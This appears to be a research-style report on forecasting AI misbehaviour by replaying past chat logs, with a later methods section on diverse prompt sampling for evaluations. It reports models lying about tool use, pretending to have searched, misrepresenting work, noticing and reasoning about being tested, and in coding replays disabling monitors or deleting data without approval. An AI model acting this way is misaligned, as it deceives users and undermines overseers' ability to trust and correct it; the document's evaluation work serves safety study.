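OpenAI already had a safety suite drawn from real usage, called Challenging Prompts, but it isn't representative because it consists of production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, shows how much results from the two kinds of sample can differ. On the challenging prompts, 17.8 percent of GPT-5.5's responses in the harassment category were unsafe. When OpenAI replayed representative traffic, it estimated that about 0.056 percent of GPT-5.5's replies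 would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second.

According to the card, error rates on the challenging prompts don't represent average traffic. They could still be useful for comparing models, because a model that does worse than its predecessor on known hard cases might also do worse in deployment. Williams and colleagues tested this on three successive releases. For each of the nine categories with challenging prompts, they checked which method correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall.

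| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

For the larger changes, challenging prompts did about as well as chance. Simulation also got 84 percent of the larger changes right across all 20 categories, including those with no challenging prompts.

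The contrast between 92 and 54 percent somewhat overstates simulation's advantage, however. It is based on only thirteen comparisons, most of them from releases that the researchers analyzed retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 alone, simulation scored four out of four, against two out of four for the alternative.

Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were in one category, extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the suite predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Simulation got all three right, but by small margins. Its estimates for the first of these releases were 0.7 and 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies. With about 200,000 replies per simulation, they differ by roughly one reply. Without the extremism comparisons, simulation was right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven times out of ten.

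Still, the extremism results show a weakness in suites built from past failures. Once models stop failing on the chosen prompts, the suite can't detect further changes in the deployment rate. The same thing happened with requests for help with non-violent crime. Williams and colleagues converted scores on challenging prompts into rates by fitting a line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to the results of the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the non-violent crime prompts, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had predicted 12.0.

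Simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rate more accurately in six of the nine categories, and a test on the average error gave a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the baseline stronger.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The simpler forecast that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one was harder to beat, even though it requires no simulation.

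Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold, which means forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases when the truth is 10. These results are less impressive than they first appear, because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others, and last month's rates would show that too.

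Before looking at real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the no-change forecast. The results did not support it. Simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies and the size of each error in brackets.

| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | No change from GPT-5.2 |
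|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 (1.04×) | 65.0 (3.2×) |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 (2.5×) | 267.7 (1.2×) |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 (1.7×) | 56.0 (1.1×) |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 (1.6×) | 17.9 (2.2×) |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 (1.0×) | 25.0 (1.6×) |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 (21×) | 11.0 (3.2×) |

The scoring rule affects how much one should read into this. The test used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If the real rate is $\theta$ and the forecast is $k\theta$, then for rare events the penalty for being wrong is approximately

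$$\theta\,(k-1-\ln k).$$

The penalty is proportional to $\theta$, so a twofold error on a misbehavior with 300 cases per 100,000 adds 100 times as much to the penalty as a twofold error on one with 3. The average therefore depends mostly on a few common categories. Simulation did much better than the other forecast on lying about tools, but did worse by a slightly larger margin on fabricated facts. Without the fabricated-facts category, simulation would have done better on average. The test is probably inconclusive, rather than evidence that the two forecasts are equally good.

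Williams and colleagues note that simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. They suggest that their pipeline has a fixed bias, which matters most when little else is changing. That is plausible, and large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much, so it has to use the forecasts for all 20, including those where assuming no change would have been better.

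The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Neither set convincingly beat the no-change forecast. The second set came closer at first (p = 0.20), but this was partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error made the no-change forecast look much better.

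### Calculator hacking

The study's best and worst results both involve calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior began with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four deployments. They found it when they audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release if the method had been in use at the time.

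This is encouraging because nobody had to think of calculator hacking and write a test for it. But it is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behavior. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after release found no new kinds of misbehavior. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out new kinds that occur more often than roughly once in 35,000 replies. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The calculation relies on the strong assumption that the audit never misses a behavior that appears ten times or more.

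For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the forecast corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replies and the real rate to about 70. The no-change forecast was also too low, but only by a factor of 3.2. The rate had tripled, and a developer who trusted the simulation would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

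### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Leaving out the subscript for the category,

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

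The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. In the first fraction on the right, only the source of the conversations changes, so it measures the shift in prompts. The second fraction compares simulated replies with real ones from the same model in the same period, so it measures the realism of the environment. If one fraction is above 1 and the other is below, the two errors partly cancel.

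The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. This supports usage-weighted sampling, since the old prompts were a fairly good guide to the new ones. However, the finding applies to ordinary chat over a few months, between models with similar abilities.

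The researchers also examined how far back the sample should go. They had chosen a long window because it includes more kinds of use and smooths out seasonal changes. They then compared how much the rate of each misbehavior varied from week to week under a single model with how much it changed from that model to the next. In the median category, the weekly variation was larger. They concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, which could also have affected the rates.

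OpenAI used the method alongside the challenging prompts for the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Simulated replies from GPT-5.4 still differed noticeably from its real ones. OpenAI called the pipeline experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates.

### Recognizing a test

Another advantage of real conversations over prompts that testers write is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognizes an evaluation may behave better than it would in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of those from each group of traditional evaluations, 5.4 percent of real conversations, and 5.1 percent of simulated conversations. The rates of explicit reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation, and about oversight in general, differed by at most a factor of 2.6 between simulated and real conversations.

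Realism is harder to maintain when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each call can depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the accidents the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 conversations between OpenAI employees and Codex. To test the simulation's realism, they asked a third model to tell the simulated continuation from the original. At first, the third model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that date, examples of past tool responses, and read-only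 access to network services.

More recent results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on 54,218 internal coding tasks replayed with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the replays and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Several models had produced the originals, so the comparison isn't exact. OpenAI puts more weight on another test, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated work for the original 42.6 percent of the time.

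In the same simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval, and Sol received 73. Both models had the same tasks, so differences in the prompts can't explain the gap, and it is too large to be likely by chance. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it had noticed the simulation, although a model can notice without saying so in its reasoning.

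### Public chat logs as a substitute

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outside evaluators can't replay them. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the transcripts.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Their forecasts of how often a misbehavior occurs were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. For a misbehavior that occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 16 or 98 with WildChat, and about 23 or 70 with OpenAI's data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category,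 they were right 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to choose between two models on a single category.

That is still a surprisingly good result for conversations that were two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, for misbehaviors whose frequencies varied by a factor of about 10,000. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the WildChat conversations date from well before that behavior appeared. Old prompts can therefore reveal new failures, as long as those failures don't depend on a new kind of request.

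WildChat was least useful for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most with agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for misalignment as a whole, and a few rates near zero may have inflated it. One would still expect larger errors in these categories, since WildChat contains little work with tools. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

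Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader distinguish a lie from a mistake. In the three-model study, hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

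#### Comparing models from different developers

A public log also allows comparisons that no company could make with its private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behavior in the replies. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial, high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

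The agreement is surprisingly close for a sample of ordinary chat and a suite of deliberately extreme situations. One explanation is that models that behave well in everyday conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider the more cautious explanation that Petri's overall scores partly reflect everyday faults, such as inventing facts or refusing harmless requests. They don't know which is right. As with capability benchmarks, the choice of models probably also increased the agreement, because the group included older and newer models and alignment scores had improved over time.

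There is also some risk that an OpenAI judge favors other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Consent and privacy

The people in a log never exactly match the people who use the model. WildChat's users found a free service on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and knew that their conversations would become public. Sheahan and Carroll expected that such a log might underrepresent sensitive uses. LMArena, a public site where visitors vote on models' answers, also skews toward people who like trying out models. The users in OpenAI's sample had a setting enabled that allowed the company to use their data, but they may seldom think about it while typing. That probably makes their conversations more natural, but it also makes them much harder to share.

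OpenAI automatically removes account identifiers and identifying details before replaying anything, and publishes only totals. This protects users but can affect the measurements. The GPT-5.5 simulation suggested an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI believes that removing identifying details may have caused false alarms in that category. The same category contributed most to the inaccuracy of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, though the researchers do not connect the two.

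Privacy also prevents anyone outside the company from recounting the failures, so outsiders have to take the real rates on trust. Registering the forecasts publicly helps, because it makes them harder to change quietly later. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers check public collections of consented conversations against their private data, as they did with WildChat. Outside evaluators could then use those collections knowing roughly how large the errors are. So far, this check covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat may predict the behavior of other companies' models less well because it consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models.

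### When people start using a model differently

Even a perfect log covers only past requests, and the mix of requests can change. Williams and colleagues list several possible causes, including new tools, world events, the seasons, and changes in privacy rules that alter which conversations are available. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do.

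A more capable model can itself cause such a change. If people learn that a model can work on a task unsupervised for hours, they will start giving it tasks that nobody would have given its predecessor. The old log contains few or no such tasks, so drawing a larger sample from it doesn't help. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long-running work after several incidents. It then built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen, on the grounds that an evaluation should match real use in the length of its tasks as well as their mix. Improvements on those tests carried over to safer behavior in use, but the company could write the tests only because the failures had already happened.

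A developer can reduce the problem by letting its own staff use the model first. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions, some with GPT-5.4 and some with an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The second group shows what OpenAI's employees, at least, ask for once they have the new model. The mix of internal work also keeps changing. In the Astra simulation, OpenAI found more reasoning about grading and monitoring than in its earlier measurements for GPT-5.6, and attributed the increase to a change in the conversations.

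Some dangerous situations never appear in the log of a chat product. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models and reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also discussed how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real-world behavior. A sample of everyday requests would be unlikely to include a setting like the ones in those incidents. It also wouldn't reliably catch very rare failures, such as those that occur in one in ten million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own simulations at about one in 200,000 messages.

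After release, a developer can review real conversations with the new model and need not sample them uniformly. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. A reviewer who reads only these conversations will find about twice as many violations per hour, including some that the users seem not to have noticed. However, the share of violations among them is a poor estimate of how common violations are overall, and the sample leaves out users who are happy with bad advice.

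## Choosing prompts that differ from each other

A random sample of traffic is as repetitive as the traffic. If one request in ten asks for help with a cover letter, about 100 of 1,000 sampled prompts will do the same, and the tester will probably learn very little from the hundredth. Diversity sampling gives most of those places to other kinds of request. The usual methods use embeddings to measure how similar each pair of prompts is, then look for a set whose members are far apart.

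Of the methods for choosing varied prompts, the determinantal point process (DPP) has the most developed theory. It draws random subsets in which similar items seldom appear together. It comes from the physics of fermions, particles that repel one another. *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) did much to popularize it in machine learning, applying it to tasks such as finding varied search results and summarizing news.

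### Similarity as volume

Let $L$ be a table with one row and one column for each prompt in the pool. The entry $L_{ij}$ is the similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$, and every prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself. For a subset $S$, let $L_S$ be the smaller table that keeps only the rows and columns of the prompts in $S$. A DPP gives each subset the probability

$$P(S)=\frac{\det(L_S)}{\det(I+L)},$$

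where $I$ is the identity matrix and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For two prompts with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$. If the similarities are cosines between embeddings of length 1, this is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two embeddings span. The area is 0 when the embeddings are identical and 1 when they are perpendicular. For larger sets, the determinant is a squared volume, as *Diversifying Sparsity Using Variational Determinantal Point Processes* (2014) explains.

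Volume also captures redundancy that doesn't show up in any single pair. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, point out that an item may be a simple combination of two others, in which case it adds no volume even if it isn't very similar to either. A medical question in Spanish might be close to such a combination if the suite already has medical questions in English and everyday questions in Spanish. It may still not be redundant as a test, since the model may fail on exactly that combination.

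### Three prompts and two places

Suppose a pool contains three prompts and the tester can use two. Prompts A and B both ask how to restart a router, in different words, and have a similarity of 0.9. Prompt C asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others.

| Pair | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 | 8.8% |
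| A and C | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 45.6% |
| B and C | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 45.6% |

The determinants add up to 2.17, and dividing each by this total gives the probabilities. C appears in 91 percent of draws, and A and B in 54 percent each. In a simple random sample of two, each prompt would appear 67 percent of the time.

The example fixes the number of prompts in advance. In an ordinary DPP the number is random, and from this pool it would return an empty suite 16 percent of the time and a single prompt 47 percent of the time. Kulesza and Taskar's *K-DPPs* proposed a fixed-size version for cases where the desired number is known, which considers only subsets of $k$ items. If no two prompts were at all similar, every subset of $k$ would be equally likely, and the method would reduce to simple random sampling.

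Real pools have far too many subsets to list, so a program draws the sample in steps.

1. It breaks $L$ down into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions along which the prompts vary. Each has an eigenvalue that measures the amount of variation.
2. It draws $k$ of these directions at random, with a higher chance for sets whose eigenvalues have a large product.
3. It describes each prompt by its $k$ coordinates in those directions and draws one prompt with probability proportional to the squared length of this list.
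4. It removes from every other prompt's list the part that points the same way as the chosen prompt's, then draws again using the new lengths. It repeats this until it has $k$ prompts.

After A enters the sample, B has little length left and will probably not follow, whereas C keeps nearly all of its length.

### Weighting a diverse sample

Because the tester knows each prompt's chance of selection, the Horvitz–Thompson weights from the section on random samples work here too. Suppose the model fails on both router questions and answers the medical one correctly, so its true failure rate on the pool is 67 percent. The plain average over two prompts drawn from the DPP is 100 percent for A and B and 50 percent for the other pairs, which comes to 54 percent over many draws. The weighted estimates are 123 percent and 61 percent, and these average 67 percent. (A failure rate above 100 percent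 is impossible, of course. Single estimates can miss badly in such a tiny pool, even though the method is right on average.)

Weighting removes the bias, but the precision depends on which prompts the model fails. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Model fails on | True failure rate | Simple random sample | Weighted DPP sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 67% | 24 | 17 |
| C only | 33% | 24 | 10 |
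| A only | 33% | 24 | 31 |

The diverse sample is more precise than a random one if the model passes both router questions or fails both. If the model passes only one, the diverse sample is worse, because it seldom includes both questions and gives a large weight to the one it includes.

The same thing happens in pools of any size. Loonis and Mary (2015), in *Determinantal sampling designs*, work out the variance using a second table, $K=(I+L)^{-1}L$. For a DPP of varying size, the inclusion probabilities of one prompt and of a pair are

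$$\pi_i=K_{ii},\qquad \pi_{ij}=K_{ii}K_{jj}-K_{ij}^2.$$

Similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$ lowers their chance of appearing together in the sample by $K_{ij}^2$. The variance of the weighted failure rate falls by a corresponding amount for every pair of prompts that both fail. If a model's failures occur in clusters of similar prompts, these reductions add up to a large drop in variance.

The inclusion probabilities are harder to compute when the size is fixed. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes* (Barthelmé, Amblard and Tremblay, 2018) reports that the exact method suffers from numerical errors and recommends an approximation in most cases. The approximation uses an ordinary DPP whose average size is $k$, which gives nearly the same inclusion probabilities as the fixed-size DPP when the pool is large. The match is poor in the three-prompt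 pool, where the ordinary DPP would include C 81 percent of the time instead of 91, but the difference disappears as the pool grows.

A tester can also choose the inclusion probabilities first. Loonis and Mary construct fixed-size designs with whatever probabilities the tester specifies, such as the same chance for every prompt or a higher chance for requests that users send more often. Similar prompts still tend not to appear together. Stratified sampling with one random prompt per stratum is a simple case, in which two prompts from the same stratum never both appear. A sample can therefore, in principle, be both representative and diverse. According to *Two-stage indirect determinantal sampling designs* (2025), constructing a suitable table $K$ is still one of the main difficulties in using these designs.

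### Searching for the most diverse set

Papers on benchmark prompts usually use a DPP to define which sets are diverse, then search for the set with the highest determinant instead of drawing one at random. Yao and colleagues do this with three of their six DPP methods. The other three search for the set that shares the most information with the prompts left out.

Finding the exact best set is NP-hard, so it is impractical for a large pool. Hemmi, Oki and colleagues (2022) note in *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* that a greedy algorithm often finds very good sets. At each step, it adds the prompt that makes the determinant largest, and it never removes a prompt it has added.

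Chen and colleagues found a fast way to do this. For each remaining prompt, their program stores $d_i^2$, the squared length of the part of its embedding that the chosen prompts don't account for. Adding prompt $i$ multiplies the determinant by $d_i^2$, so the program takes the prompt with the largest value, lowers the other prompts' values according to their overlap with it, and repeats. In the three-prompt pool, every value starts at 1, and the program takes A because it is first in the list. The values are then 0.19 for B and 0.99 for C, so it takes C, and it will make the same choices every time.

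The next table compares this with the random methods, again for a model that fails on A and B.

| Method | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average estimate (truth: 67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| DPP draw, plain average | 54% | 54% | 91% | 54% |
| DPP draw, weighted | 54% | 54% | 91% | 67% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

B's inclusion probability is zero under greedy search, so no weight can correct the estimate. The score will be 50 percent whether or not the model fails on B. There is also no sampling error to calculate, because running the search again gives the same suite. The method is repeatable, but the estimate may be wrong by the same amount every time.

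Greedy search has an advantage for finding failures, however, because it always includes the medical question, while the random draw leaves it out 9 percent of the time. A tester who only wants to know whether the model gives dangerous medical advice has no reason to accept that risk. To estimate a failure rate, a tester should instead draw from the DPP once and publish the prompts with their inclusion probabilities, which makes the suite as reproducible as a greedy one.

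When every prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself, all prompts tie for the first choice, and whichever is picked influences all the later choices. Yao and colleagues had this problem when they used a determinant-based method to select whole benchmarks, and wrote that the first one "can be arbitrarily bad". An arbitrary first choice matters much more in a suite of five prompts than in one of 200.

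### Quality, similarity and cost

Some prompts may be more useful than others, for instance because a wrong answer would do more harm. A DPP can take account of this through a quality score $q_i$ for each prompt. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, the tester sets $L_{ij}=q_i\,s_{ij}\,q_j$, and the determinant splits into two parts:

$$\det(L_S)=\Big(\prod_{i\in S}q_i^2\Big)\det(s_S).$$

In the three-prompt pool, doubling A's quality raises its chance of selection from 54 to 83 percent and lowers B's from 54 to 31 percent. Chen and colleagues used a film's predicted relevance to a viewer as its quality score, and added a setting that controls how much quality counts relative to diversity. In a weighted random draw, quality scores change which prompts are likely to appear without biasing the failure rate, but in a greedy search they change the evaluation's result.

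Some researchers measure similarity with the dot product of two embeddings, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Embedding length then acts as an unintended quality score, favoring prompts with longer embeddings. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring length.

The choice of similarity measure, or kernel, has other consequences. With cosines or dot products, a set can't contain more prompts than the embedding has dimensions, because any larger set has a determinant of zero. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, needed large subsets of training examples and therefore used a radial basis function instead,

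$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of example $i$. This has no such limit. A larger $\gamma$ means that only very close neighbors count as similar. For a suite of 200 prompts with embeddings of a thousand or more numbers, the limit hardly matters.

Negative similarities cause a subtler problem. Two embeddings that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1, so the determinant is $1-(-1)^2=0$, the same as for two copies of one prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing each cosine $c$ with $(1+c)/2$, so that opposites have a similarity of zero. The problem is more likely when researchers subtract the average embedding from each prompt's embedding before comparing them, because this makes many similarities negative. Yao and colleagues did this in one of their versions.

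Greedy search takes on the order of $k^2N$ steps to select $k$ prompts from a pool of $N$. Selecting 200 prompts from 61,498 takes about 2.5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds or minutes. Wang and colleagues consider greedy search feasible for several hundred thousand examples. A random draw takes a similar number of steps once the program has the eigenvectors, but finding them can take on the order of $N^3$ steps. Kulesza and Taskar avoid this for large pools by using an equivalent table with one row for each dimension of the embedding instead of one for each prompt.

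### Taking the farthest prompt

Greedy k-center needs no determinants. The program starts with any prompt, then repeatedly adds the one whose nearest chosen prompt is farthest away. The inputs are a distance between prompts and the number $k$. The output is an ordered list, which the tester can cut off at any length, and a radius

$$r(S)=\max_i\min_{j\in S}d(i,j).$$

Every prompt in the pool lies within distance $r$ of some prompt in the suite. The tester can check this form of coverage without naming any categories.

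Finding the set of $k$ prompts with the smallest radius is also NP-hard, but the greedy radius is never more than twice the smallest possible. Suppose the program has chosen $k$ prompts and the farthest remaining one is at distance $r$. These $k+1$ prompts are all at least $r$ apart. In any other suite of $k$, two of them must share the same nearest member. That member is at least $r/2$ from one of them, so the suite's radius is at least $r/2$.

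K-center works because it uses the distance to the *nearest* chosen prompt. When Ailem and colleagues found that farthest-first selection distorted benchmark scores, they were using the average distance to all the chosen prompts instead. If prompts lie on a line and those at 0, 1 and 10 are already chosen, a prompt at 9.9 has an average distance of 6.3 from them, and one at 5.5 has an average of only 4.8. The average rule therefore adds 9.9, which is almost a copy of 10, while k-center adds 5.5. Their result is a warning about spreading prompts out in general, but it is not a direct test of k-center.

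The main weakness of k-center is that it tends to select outliers. Suppose a pool of 60,000 prompts includes 30 damaged ones, such as fragments of web code or text in a broken encoding, each unlike any other prompt in the pool. A random sample of 100 would contain 0.05 of these on average, while a k-center suite of the same size could contain all 30. A DPP has the same problem, since C in the three-prompt pool would still appear 91 percent of the time if it were a string of random characters. But the weights of a DPP sample limit the effect of such prompts on the estimated failure rate.

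Someone has to read the selected prompts, because deleting outliers automatically could also remove the unusual prompts that diversity sampling is supposed to find. For example, a plea for help in a language with few speakers may be just as far from the other prompts as a damaged file. Reading every prompt is manageable for a suite of 100.

Exact duplicates don't cause this problem. The distance between them is zero, so k-center won't take a second copy until nothing else is left. A DPP sample can't contain both copies, but duplication still makes it more likely that one of them is chosen. If the pool contained two copies of C, the chance that one of them appears would rise from 91 to 95 percent. The popularity of a request therefore has some effect on a DPP sample but almost none on k-center.

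### Keeping a minimum distance

With k-center, the tester chooses the number of prompts and gets whatever spacing results. With a maximum independent set, the tester instead sets a minimum distance $\theta$, and the program looks for the largest set of prompts that are all more than $\theta$ apart from each other.

*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* treats choosing prompts that differ from each other as a network problem. Each prompt is a point, and a link joins any two prompts whose distance is at most $\theta$. An independent set is a set of points with no links between them. To make $\theta$ comparable across embeddings, the researchers set it as a percentile of the distances between prompts. At the 20th percentile, the closest fifth of all pairs are linked.

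The simplest algorithm takes the prompt with the fewest links, deletes that prompt and all its neighbors from the network, and repeats until nothing is left. In the three-prompt pool, with distance defined as one minus similarity and $\theta=0.5$, only A and B have a link. The program takes C, then either A or B. If $\deg(i)$ is the number of links that prompt $i$ has, the result always contains at least

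$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\deg(i)+1}$$

prompts, which here is ½ + ½ + 1 = 2.

This problem is NP-hard too, and even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. On a network of 1,000 prompts, the greedy algorithm took less than a second, an exact solver took between 30 and 120 seconds, and two randomized searches took up to ten minutes. Much larger pools are a problem, because 61,498 prompts at the 20th percentile would have about 378 million links. Testers need to select the prompts only once, so a slow search may still be worthwhile for a suite they will use for years.

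The tester can't choose the number of prompts directly, and the number is very sensitive to the threshold. Averaged over four benchmarks, it fell from about 231 with the threshold at the 10th percentile to about 11 at the 95th. Several sets may also tie for largest, just as A and B are interchangeable in the small example.

More seriously, looking for the largest set tends to exclude typical prompts. If Q lies between P and R and has links to both, the program will keep P and R and drop Q, even though Q best represents the three. This probably happens on a large scale. At the 20th percentile, one version of the method kept 281 of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic benchmark. With the same number of links placed at random, the largest set would have contained only about 35 questions. The real links must be concentrated in crowded regions, so many of the 281 questions probably come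 from the sparse edges.

Spacing prompts evenly does not guarantee an even mix of subjects either. With 14 categories, an equal share would be 7.1 percent. The selection reduced mathematics from 12.5 to 6.4 percent and physics from 11.8 to 6.4 percent, but it raised biology from 5.9 to 11.7 percent, farther from an equal share than before.

The number of settings also creates an opportunity for abuse. The researchers tried six embeddings, three distance measures, six thresholds and four algorithms, or 432 combinations for each benchmark. A developer could try them all and publish the suite on which its model looks best. The paper recommends that benchmark makers fix and disclose their settings before they evaluate any models.

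### Differences that embeddings miss

All of these methods treat two prompts as similar if their embeddings are close, so the results depend on what is embedded. Yao and colleagues embedded each prompt together with its reference answer, tests or tool definitions where these existed, and deliberately kept differences in formatting. Several of their DPP versions drew heavily on a single benchmark, even though diversity sampling is meant to avoid such concentration. They don't establish why, but formatting differences within that benchmark may have counted as variety.

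Close embeddings also don't make two prompts interchangeable. The proximity-graph researchers tested this by pairing each prompt their method had discarded with the nearest one it had kept. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, 95 percent of these pairs came from the same category. But models had the same outcome on both questions only 58.2 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for other pairs matched on category and difficulty. A model's success on the question in the suite is therefore little help in predicting whether it would have passed the one left out.

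In safety testing, a one-word difference between prompts can matter. A question about the safe dose of a painkiller for an adult and the same question about a baby will usually have similar embeddings, but a model could answer the first correctly and the second dangerously. A diversity method will probably keep only one of them, and which one may depend only on their order in the file. If the tester knows that such a distinction matters, the safest approach is to put the two kinds of question in separate strata and select diverse prompts within each.

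## Choosing prompts that stand for many others

Clustering and facility location choose a suite by how well it represents the prompts left out, so a prompt with 500 close neighbors is a better choice than one with none. Methods that spread prompts out, by contrast, tend to favor the edges of the pool.

### Centers and medoids

K-means divides the pool into $k$ clusters, where $k$ is the number of prompts the tester wants.

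1. The program picks $k$ starting centers, usually at random.
2. It assigns every prompt to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The sum of squared distances never rises from one step to the next, but the program can stop before reaching the lowest possible sum, so different starting centers may lead to different suites. Each center is an average of embeddings rather than an actual prompt, so the tester uses the prompt nearest to it.

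In k-medoids, every center is itself a prompt. The medoid of a cluster is the member with the smallest total distance to the others, and the method looks for the set $M$ of $k$ medoids that minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\min_{j\in M} d(i,j),$$

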